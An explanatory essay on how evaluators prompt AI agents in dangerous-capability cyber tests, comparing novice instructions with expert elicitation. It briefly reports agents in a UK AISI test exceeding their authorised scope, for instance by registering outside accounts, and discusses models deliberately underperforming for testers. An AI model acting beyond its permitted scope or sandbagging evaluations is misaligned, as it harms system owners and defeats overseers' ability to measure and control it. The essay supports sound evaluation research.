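# Novice instructions versus expert elicitation in dangerous-capability tests of AI agents

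## What does an operator supply when an agent is tested for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system could do serious harm or help someone do it. AI companies and government institutes run these tests before a model's release, mostly on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a threshold of capability "that unlocks severe harm". Testers cannot let the harm happen, so they set proxy tasks that resemble parts of it. Tests may ask a model questions or have it attempt tasks. Human uplift trials measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

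The choice of task depends on a threat model, a stated account of who might cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some describe the attacker in detail while others use only a label such as "low-skilled". The company Magic, for example, described a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months of time and a million dollars' worth of computing. Carter Musheno's explainer for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, pictures each actor on a ladder where some rungs (money, training, equipment) are in place before the AI system adds any, so the same model can create very different risks depending on who uses it.

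Many of the tests now concern agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical cycle. The model reads its memory of the task so far and writes a response that contains a command. The test environment runs the command and returns the output. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, adds that output to the memory, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer or uses up its allowance of steps. A simple scaffold does little more than pass commands and outputs back and forth, while an elaborate one keeps notes, draws up plans and runs several copies of the model at once.

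A common test of an agent's ability to attack computers is the capture-the-flag task, which the agent passes by recovering a hidden string, the flag, from a practice system. Scoring needs no expert. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), software looks for the flag in the agent's answer, the agent may submit up to three times, and the score is averaged over three separate runs. A cyber range is a larger practice environment, a network of several machines on which testers can safely try out attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that ends with obtaining data from a protected database.

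An agent needs an operator to give it a goal, and in a test the evaluator is the operator. No prompt is neutral, because each one gives some help and leaves some things open. For example, UK AISI ran an evaluation in July 2026 that included an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), the testers told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected practice environments and retrieve a final flag. They listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. They also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them which uses were allowed. In 19 cases agents went beyond the intended scope, for instance by registering accounts with outside services, and UK AISI regards the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause.

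The testers in that evaluation had switched off the cyber-misuse filters because they wanted to measure what the models could do. Whether safeguards would stop a user is a separate question. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international evaluation network, likewise lists safeguard testing and agent evaluation as different kinds of work.

### From advice to execution

A chatbot supplies knowledge that a person has to apply. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an intrusion must still understand the reply, type the commands, recognise errors and decide what to try next. A novice may fail at any of these steps, however good the advice is.

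*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) recounts that PentestGPT, an early AI framework for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), left a human to run the tools, while agents in a later framework, CAI, reason, run the tools and adapt to the results on their own. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes conventional scanners as passive instruments of an expert's intent, whereas people now leave critical decisions to agents. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), lists a lower barrier to entry for attackers among the main consequences.

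In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyber capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model, given the appropriate tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a human directing each step. The operator therefore still has something to contribute, and how much affects how many people could do harm with such a model.

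An evaluator can test an agent with novice instructions or with expert elicitation. Novice instructions give the agent a vague goal in everyday words, with no domain hints, task breakdown or special tooling. In expert elicitation, the evaluator skillfully uses prompting, tools, scaffolding, repeated attempts or further training to try to get the model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the agent's score under expert elicitation minus its score under novice instructions. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that real attackers vary in their skill at elicitation, their expertise and their computing resources, so they presumably fall at many points between the two.

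The novice and expert protocols differ in the wording of the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. A tester who changes all of these at once can measure the gap in the agent's performance, but can't tell which change caused it.

### Seven things an operator can supply

An operator supplies seven things: a precise goal, facts about the target, knowledge of methods, a breakdown of the task into steps, tools and a scaffold, a number of attempts, and a judgement of whether the agent has succeeded.

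A precise goal states what the agent should achieve and when it has finished. Capture-the-flag tasks supply one because the prompt asks for a particular string from a particular system. Under the opening command in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), which concerns finding software flaws, the audit ends only when the budget runs out or the agent believes that no vulnerabilities remain. A person who only wants to make money from a company has decided neither the specific goal nor the stopping point, so the agent would have to decide both. The wording of the goal also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises evaluators in its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that small differences in a prompt can produce large differences in scores.

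Facts about the target are easier to control, and several benchmarks offer their tasks at different information levels. A prompt's information level is how much it reveals about the target, from only an address to the weakness itself. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents each of its network tasks at three levels. At the lowest, the agent has only the address of an entry point. The middle level adds a map of the internal network, and the highest adds known vulnerabilities or details such as the location of leaked passwords. CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known software flaws, has four levels, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026). The lowest gives the agent only the program's source code, and the next three add, in turn, a description of the bug, the output of a crash and the corrected code.

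A professional carries knowledge of method from one job to the next. *AEGIS* (2026) compared agents' choices in a cyber exercise with what the researchers judged a skilled penetration tester would typically have done, and found that the agents lacked three professional habits. When they were unsure whether a route would work, they assumed it would not instead of trying it. They also committed to one machine without first looking around widely, and they did not prepare for foreseeable failures. An operator could put advice about these habits into any prompt.

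It is uncertain whether more written guidance would help an agent. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 180 runs in which one model attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges with the same tools and four different amounts of written guidance. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of runs with only a description of its tools and in 86.7% with the fullest manual. With this many runs, the difference could easily be due to chance, although the high starting score left little room for improvement.

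Decomposition means splitting a large goal into smaller tasks and giving them to the agent one at a time. Cybench can run each task either unguided, with only the final goal, or as a series of questions that lead towards the flag. In the guided version, the agent has one chance to answer each question and then moves on to the next, whether or not it was right. It doesn't have to plan the attack, and a mistake in the middle does not end the run.

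Tools and scaffolds often contain expertise that does not appear in the operator's own message. Liu and colleagues gave every agent the common attack programs from Kali Linux, an operating system for security work, even at their lowest information level. They also added tools chosen from their own experience of penetration testing, with short notes on how to use them. In the experiments of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the human operator wrote one message per session, but the scaffold put a standing prompt before it that described the model as an elite operator working like a state's attackers. A novice who installed the same scaffold would get that prompt too, so some expert elicitation may reach people who could not have written it.

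An operator can get a fairly dependable result from an unreliable agent by running it repeatedly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the cyber range The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of success, making ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 20% to about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Attempts cost money, however, and runs on this range have had budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Zhang asks whether success within five attempts or within a hundred is the right measure for an attacker with a given amount of time and money, and the safety policies leave this open.

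Repeated attempts are of little use to someone who cannot tell which ones worked. Test designs often supply this judgement. The prompt in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points the agent to a script that reports, after every trial input, whether the target program crashed. The scaffold in *Co-RedTeam* (2026) includes a separate "evaluation agent" that compares each result with what the other agents expected and recommends a next step.

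The operator's judgement also includes deciding whether the agent should continue. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two models up to 2,000 turns to develop known flaws in a JavaScript engine into working attacks. Without prompting to continue, the agents stopped before using all their turns in more than nine runs out of ten, sometimes stating that further progress was not feasible. In other runs, the software answered every stop with a fixed request to continue, and summarised the history when it grew too long. The average number of verified capabilities then rose from 3.07 to 4.90 out of 16 for one model and from 3.02 to 5.39 for the other. The request contained no security knowledge, so an untrained operator could have typed it, provided they did not accept the agent's claim that nothing more was possible.

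### One task at four levels

A made-up task shows how these things combine. A cyber range imitates a small company, with a public website, an office network behind it and a customer database containing one marked record. The agent passes if it retrieves the record. The model, the range and the scoring stay the same while the operator's contribution grows.

| Level | What the operator provides, in outline | What is new |
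|---|---|---|
| 1 | One sentence: "Get into this company's systems and bring me something valuable", with the address of the website. The agent runs once, in an ordinary scaffold. | Nothing beyond a wish and an address |
| 2 | The message names the customer database, describes the marked record, and asks the agent to continue until it holds that record. | A precise goal, with a simple test of success |
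| 3 | The operator adds general working advice (survey everything within reach before choosing, try doubtful routes, keep notes), the usual stages of such a job, a security toolkit with usage notes, and several attempts, and reviews each of them. | Knowledge of method, decomposition in general terms, tools and scaffold, attempts, expert judgement |
| 4 | The operator adds a map of the office network, the machine that has a weakness, the kind of weakness, and a list of tasks that names each machine in order. | Facts about the target, and decomposition that depends on them |

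A layperson could write the level 2 message after some thought about what they wanted. Level 3 takes training but no knowledge of the company. The level 4 brief, however, includes a map of the internal network, which an outsider would not normally have before the attack began. Working out how the machines connect is part of the work that the test should measure.

Decomposition appears twice in the table for this reason. An expert can list the usual stages of an intrusion for any target, but a list of which machines to approach, and in what order, already contains much of the solution.

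Published benchmarks with graded prompts mostly cover the range between levels 3 and 4. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 80 practice environments built around weaknesses in the way networked systems communicate, with prompts at three levels. The most helpful prompt explains the attack and gives guidance on each step. The second gives the explanation without the steps. The third also omits the explanation and the layout of the system, and gives only the access points, the permitted actions, the budget and the desired effect. The objective, scoring and budget are the same at every level, so the comparison isolates the effect of guidance.

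It also means that the barest prompt in such a benchmark is quite different from a novice's instructions. The agent lacks facts about the target, but it has an exact objective and, in AgentCyberRange, an expert's toolkit and three attempts. Its score with that prompt may well overstate what it would do for someone who typed the sentence at level 1.

### Answer hints and general skill

An operator can supply answer hints, which reveal part of the solution to one particular task, or general skill, which any expert would bring to a target they had never seen. Both raise an agent's score and can look like "expert guidance" in a write-up, but only general skill also helps the operator with other targets.

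METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew a similar line in its elicitation guidelines. If an agent fails because it lacks a fact or piece of advice that is useful on every task, such as how its own tools work, the evaluator should fix the problem, because a single piece of text in the prompt would have prevented it. If the missing fact or advice applies to only one task, the failure counts as a real limit of the agent. The evaluator may work on such limits using practice tasks, but leaves them uncorrected in the final test. METR offered these recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this neatly.

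Domain expertise and general skill probably do not separate cleanly, at least in security work. METR counts a lack of domain expertise among the real limits. Yet a single general manual of penetration testing would help with every task in a set made up only of penetration tests. For a comparison between novice and expert operators, it seems best to class such a manual as general skill, because an expert would already know its contents and a novice would not.

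Cybench shows how easily questions that break a task into steps can also give away answers. In one task, the agent is asked which file contains the flaw that lets an intruder past a login check. The next question names that file and asks about a detail inside it. In an example run that Zhang and colleagues print, an agent using GPT-4o got the file wrong, read the correct name in the next question, answered everything else correctly and captured the flag. This counted as a success with guidance, but the run doesn't show how much of that success came from breaking the task down and how much from giving the agent the answer.

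Test designers can check whether a task's wording gives away the answer. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents work, includes this check when each task is written. The request must state the goal but not the solution, prescribe no steps towards a fix, and read like something a real practitioner would write.

Some hints are realistic, however. When the maker of an open-source program publishes a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old, and an agent at CyberGym's highest level can do roughly the same. Miao and colleagues designed their most helpful prompt to represent an attacker who works from a published vulnerability report. Whether a fact belongs in the prompt therefore depends on the threat model. A published vulnerability may belong there even when the imagined operator is a novice, because a novice could copy the report into the chat without understanding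 it. The internal map of a private network belongs there only if the attacker is an insider or has already broken in.

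## Why do most evaluators elicit as strongly as they can?

Most evaluators try to get an agent's best performance, even when the attackers they worry about include beginners. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven of the twelve developers with published policies intend their tests not to underestimate a model's full capabilities.

Most evaluators elicit as strongly as they can mainly because a failure is weaker evidence than a success. Breaking into a practice network proves that an agent can do it, but an agent that fails may lack the ability or may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, concludes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that tests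 cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Evaluators elicit strongly to reduce the chance that a low score reflects their shortcomings rather than the model's. Some early scores were far too low. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a set of capture-the-flag tasks on which researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o. Another team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work on the agent around it.

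### UK AISI's protocol

UK AISI says in its July 2025 elicitation protocol, part of its *Science of Evaluations* series, that it wants to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities". It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computation.

Much of the checklist is ordinary experimental method. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against data leaking from the tuning tasks into the final test. They also report techniques that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The rest is the craft of fixing gross failures, checking that the agent uses its tools properly, and working through the prompting techniques that might raise its score. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and admits that current methods often transfer poorly from one model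 or task to another. The "upper limit" therefore depends partly on who did the elicitation.

Evaluators can also take elicitation too far. Someone who keeps rewriting a prompt against the same tasks may end up including hints to their answers, which makes the score too high. Drawing on UK AISI's protocol, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five for exploration, roughly 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final run. Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 40 tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for the final run, so a single task would move the score by about 8 to 12 percentage points.

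UK AISI notes that elicitation experiments can also help show what a model could do for each type of attacker. For example, an evaluator could leave out the multi-agent scaffolds that a poorly equipped attacker could not run. NAAIMES likewise defines elicitation as reaching the level of capability relevant to the question, which is not always the highest.

### Standing in for the attacker

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains when a strong test can support a claim of safety. The test has to establish an upper bound on how dangerously the model will perform in actual use. Such a bound could fail in two ways. A person might get more out of the model than the testers did, through better prompts, a better scaffold or further training. Or the model might behave more dangerously in use than in the test without anyone's skilled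 effort, for instance because it had deliberately underperformed for the testers. Redwood calls work to address the first problem "human-bounding elicitation" and work to address the second "generalization-bounding elicitation". The choice between novice and expert instructions mostly concerns the first.

In human-bounding elicitation, a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The bound holds if the red team is at least as dangerous as those people, so the evaluator has to compare the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing and are each likely to be more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists should fail too. The contractors are not more competent than the whole open-source community, which keeps inventing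 better scaffolds, but they can read the same published research that a terrorist can.

This argument only requires the red team to outdo the attackers in the threat model, and any effort beyond that is a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of developers' policies, likewise scores developers on whether they justify that their elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. But evaluators rarely know who the attackers will be, and a company that offers a model to the public has to consider all of them. The simplest way to outdo most of them is to elicit as strongly as possible.

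### A release is hard to undo

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download them, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards fairly easily. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier and recommends testing them for worst-case misuse before release.

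OpenAI ran such a test on its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps a million dollars or more for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's own methods to train the model further on security exercises. Its score on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it completed none of the cyber ranges without hints. These results, with similar work in biology, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

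One objection is that this attacker may not exist, because few groups have such resources and those that do may have easier ways to cause harm. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach a 75% success rate on the professional tasks. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching for flaws in open-source code on its own machines, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A high score that depended on so many attempts would exaggerate the danger to live systems.

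The objection is much weaker when the score is low. If a well-equipped team tries hard and gets little out of a model, people with fewer resources should get little too, whether or not any real attacker resembles the imagined one. Only a high score leaves the evaluator unsure which attackers it applies to. The argument from irreversibility is also weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can still restrict or withdraw it.

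### Some attackers are experts

For some threat models, expert elicitation is realistic because the attackers would do more than give the model a vague instruction and wait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly report that attackers, some of them linked to nation-states, are using their models in cyber operations. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up what they already do.

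However, the evaluator may be weaker than these attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum, because they used few training tasks and simple scaffolds. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's score on easy capture-the-flag tasks by more than 40% over its starting point, using only the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and no help from a stronger model. They argue that most audits ignore the possibility of improving an agent this way.

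A state could also spend far more on each attack. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on two cyber ranges rose with the computing budget without levelling off. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a million dollars would buy 100,000 runs, probably more than any evaluator would make.

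Evaluators can bring in more skill at elicitation and state more exactly what their results show. Petrov and Volkov propose paying outside teams to compete at elicitation, as they did in two contests with $7,500 in prizes. Wei and colleagues propose fixing the attacker's computing budget and measuring how much the agent improves within it. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget, because a score that is still rising when the test ends is only a lower bound on the agent's capability.

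Test results do not show what a state could achieve with untested resources. The same result can therefore be a generous upper bound for an amateur and a lower bound for an intelligence agency, and calling it "the model's maximum capability" hides that difference.

### Novices can install what experts build

An expert's score under strong elicitation today may be a fair estimate of what a novice will get from the same model in a year, because experts' techniques spread. Once an expert has worked out a good scaffold or prompt, other people can install it, or a company may build it into an ordinary product.

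Petrov and Volkov's first contest, in March 2025, gives this argument some support. Teams had 48 hours to let their agents attempt 20 capture-the-flag challenges. The makers of the CAI framework had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, and their agent solved 19. Petrov and Volkov's own organisation, Palisade Research, entered Anthropic's off-the-shelf programming agent, Claude Code, with a prompt for this kind of challenge, and it also solved 19.

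In a second contest that month, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and the Claude Code entry solved 5. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with external machines, and Palisade had not designed its setup for that. The tie in the first contest came partly from easy tasks, since four of the seven agents solved 19. On the harder set, the specialists' preparation mattered a great deal. Still, a software maker can add a connection to external machines for every user at once.

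Other parts of expertise are harder to build into software that novices can download. A scaffold can contain general skill but not the layout of a private network, and it may not replace an expert who reads each run and notices when the agent is on the wrong track. Palisade's staff were also specialists who knew which agent to choose and what to put in the prompt. If a test includes private facts about the target or constant expert supervision, its score may not show what any novice could do, now or later.

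By this argument, evaluators should make full use of the parts of expert elicitation that could spread, such as tools, general prompts and automated planning, and keep private facts and live supervision out of the estimate. It is much less clear how long those parts would take to spread. A developer may have years to prepare if a method stays in a research laboratory, but almost no time if a popular product includes it next month.

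### Later tools will improve the same model

A model released today will also run in scaffolds that nobody has written yet. The International AI Safety Report notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured. UK AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, a once prohibitive budget can become affordable. It therefore hopes to use strong elicitation as a forecast, since a result that takes great effort now may indicate what will be ordinary later.

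No red team can reproduce years of future research, though, and Redwood doubts that a developer could find a substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community". It proposes testing under conditions that resemble the present, then testing again as methods improve. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can respond if a later test gives a worse result. With open weights, the developer can warn people after a second test but can't undo the release, so it needs a larger safety margin at the start.

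### When every model sets off the alarm

Evaluators who accept all these arguments will keep adding tools, attempts and safety margins, and may eventually reach the same alarming conclusion about every new model. There are already signs of this. The Singapore Consensus cites three leading developers that could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests, so evaluators can hardly use those tasks to tell which of the two is more dangerous.

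UK AISI's tests no longer separated the models mainly because the tasks were too easy, not because elicitation was too strong. The models could solve them within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what the institute uses elsewhere. Harder tasks would separate the models again. The test of gpt-oss also shows that strong elicitation can produce a reassuring result, at least for a model well below the frontier of its time. And if skilled attackers can do serious damage with every leading model, a test that raises an alarm about all of them is correct.

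Evaluators can also delay full elicitation. According to *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, weak elicitation is acceptable as long as the developer runs the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. But weak elicitation may make it hard to tell how close the model is to that threshold. A developer would need to allow for the elicitation gap seen in earlier models, and assume that the new model's gap will not be much larger.

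None of these replies makes a high score much more useful to the people who have to act on it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) says that researchers have many tools for testing upper-bound capability, but that it remains unclear how to turn the findings into practical guidance for defenders. A hospital's security staff may learn that an expert can guide a model through a long attack on a practice network, and still not know whether to prepare for a few dozen capable attackers or many thousands.

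## What is the case for instructing agents as a novice would?

The number of attackers a hospital should prepare for depends on how much an operator has to know, since far more people can type a vague request than can plan an intrusion. Novice instructions test whether an agent can succeed when the operator contributes almost nothing. Expert elicitation can't show this because the expert always contributes a great deal.

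If a threat model describes an unskilled person, a prompt that this person could not have written tests the help a model gives to someone more skilled. Many threat models concern people with little skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk to the help a model gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, study low-skill opportunistic attackers because they think this group stands to gain the most from AI-written code. Irregular, a company whose cyber tests OpenAI and Anthropic use, built *CyScenarioBench* around operators who leave the planning and troubleshooting to the model. The benchmark is meant to separate models that merely speed up capable attackers from models that create new ones.

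### The missing plan

Untrained people who want to break into a company usually don't know where to start, what to do next or how to recover from a mistake. An expert's prompt often gives the agent a plan that covers all of this. If the agent then succeeds, the evaluator learns that the agent can carry out a plan, but not whether it could have made one.

According to Irregular, models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or deal with their own errors. If a tester splits the goal into steps in advance, the test leaves out the part that such a model would have failed. Even research on novices can do this. Che and colleagues divided each of their eight tasks into substeps, which experts checked. That suits their question of whether models will help with steps that look harmless, but a real novice would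 not have such a list.

Semgrep, a security company, ran a similar test on a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. According to Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, several other models searched the whole file that contained the flaw, and none identified it correctly. The models came closer when given only the relevant function, but none found the flaw reliably. Anyone who can point to the right function has already done much of the search, and even the whole-file prompt depended on someone choosing the file. A forum post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, makes the same complaint about how people cited a study by another firm, AISLE, which did not show that a user could match Mythos's results simply by asking a cheap model to find security problems in a large codebase.

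Experts also contribute after the prompt is written. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. Those vendors were defenders, who lose time on every false alarm. An attacker who needs only one working route may be able to tolerate more false alarms.

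### A sign that skill no longer limits attackers

As long as attackers need skill, agents should score poorly when given vague goals, even while their scores under expert elicitation rise. Once agents can plan for themselves, their scores with novice instructions should start to catch up. An evaluator who gave each new model the same novice prompts could detect this change, perhaps before many criminals notice it.

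Scores under strong elicitation can't give this warning, and they may also reach the maximum. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, without human help and with safeguards off. An agent can work without human help and still start from a specialist's prompt, so this result alone doesn't show what a layperson could achieve.

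The closest thing to a demonstration comes from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial with 157 people in which almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. In a later test, described in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026), the agent Claude Code received the same challenges with prompts "lacking any meaningful cyber knowledge". It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. A person stepped in only occasionally, to work around hung processes.

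This is good evidence that lack of knowledge was no longer much of an obstacle on these tasks. It doesn't measure the elicitation gap, because there was no comparison with expert prompts. The models were also newer than those in the human trial and ran as agents instead of chatbots, so the improvement has at least two possible causes. A capture-the-flag challenge also supplies a precise goal and a target that nobody is defending, and a criminal can't count on either.

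A success with novice instructions is more informative than a success with expert instructions, because it shows that the agent did not need an expert's help.

### Capability scores and real attacks

Another argument for novice instructions is that realistic prompts should predict realistic outcomes. It draws on a broader complaint in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), then at Cisco. They start from the usual three parts of risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how much harm it will do. A capability test identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate.

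The rest of that estimate depends on whether attackers would bother to use the capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask whether it cuts costs, lets attackers reach many victims at once, requires little expertise, and gets past existing defences at least as well as older methods. To estimate the amount of harm, they consider who would adopt the capability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

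Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as a cautionary example. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The pair suspect that writing the emails was never what limited attackers, though they concede that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

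Lukošiūtė and Swanda's worked case concerns attackers who use a chatbot as an assistant. They wrote 100 technical requests based on a standard catalogue of attack techniques and put them to three models, five times each. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without greatly reducing costs or enabling complete novices to carry out whole attacks. An evaluator who looked only at the compliance and accuracy figures might have raised an alarm.

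The scores in this case are measured, but the adoption and harm factors are the researchers' unquantified judgements, so someone else could apply the same framework and reach a different verdict. The requests also left out some stages of an attack, including the first break-in and the movement from one machine to another.

The prompts were also not a novice's, because they named operating systems, tools and programming languages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda avoided broad requests, such as how to hack an agency's database, because they thought small, specific questions better reflected how an attacker would use a chatbot. In a separate note, *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, Lukošiūtė also distrusts tests that draw out too little of a model's ability. She cites a case where one team concluded that a model lacked an ability and another team then saturated the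 benchmark with a better scaffold. She thinks a test should imitate its threat model accurately, whether or not the attacker is skilled.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework, which separates capability from risk, has held up better than their verdict. In early 2025, they wrote that agents often took custom scaffolding and great skill to build, and that more attackers might adopt them if this changed. It has since changed. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, 80% had misused its ready-made agent Claude Code, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Later researchers have kept the distinction. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats capability and risk separately, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of linked events, to help set risk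 thresholds under uncertainty.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts numbers on some of the factors that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had judged by eye. One of its measures is the change in the volume of attacks:

volume uplift = (attempts × actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts × actors, without AI)

If AI lets ten times as many people attack, and each makes as many attempts as before, the number of attempted attacks rises tenfold. Expert elicitation provides little evidence about how many people would attack. A test with novice instructions can show whether lack of skill would still stop people from attacking, though not how many of them want to.

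Most of these sources, including Lukošiūtė and Swanda, argue for realistic tests but not specifically for novice instructions. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* does the same, finding single-task tests insufficient to capture real attacks. CSIS wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model, but doesn't prescribe how to word a prompt. Sperisen and colleagues used naive prompts, but their main recommendation for future tests is to add active defenders. Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closest to an argument for novice instructions, because it is meant to measure a model's ability to plan on behalf of an unskilled operator. The rest of the case is an inference that realistic prompts should be vague if the realistic attacker has no training.

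### Novices learn

Real novices may not stay as ignorant as test designers assume. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) notes that collections of prompts for attacking AI systems circulate on discussion platforms, and that young hackers build their skills from free material. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one inexperienced penetration tester for almost a year as they learned to use the CAI framework. Someone with that much practice would presumably give an agent much better instructions. A beginner can also ask the model what an attack usually involves, or how to phrase the next request.

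When the model supplies the better prompt, however, a novice test should count the improvement, because it is part of what the model can do for a novice. The operator could start with a vague goal, ask for a plan, approve it, report errors and tell the agent to keep going. None of this takes security knowledge, and Kang and colleagues found that a fixed request to continue was enough to improve results considerably. Evaluators can simulate such an operator. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) has a second model play the user over several turns, but that user may become more knowledgeable when vague requests fail, which a novice test would have to forbid.

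Copied prompts are harder to deal with. Public prompts belong in the test for the same reason published vulnerabilities do. But evaluators can't include prompts that nobody has written yet, so they would have to repeat the test as better prompts spread.

The objection therefore shows that a single vague message with no follow-up is an inadequate test, because even a mildly persistent beginner would do better. It is weaker against a test over several turns. Some attackers also seem to put in very little effort. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes one who often gave only vague prompts and let the agent fill in the gaps.

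### Which novice?

The word "novice" can describe people with very different skills. Anthropic says that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on other people's machines, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They were novices in security, but as professional software engineers they would know what to ask for and could probably tell whether the result worked. A teenager who has never opened a command line might not be able to do either.

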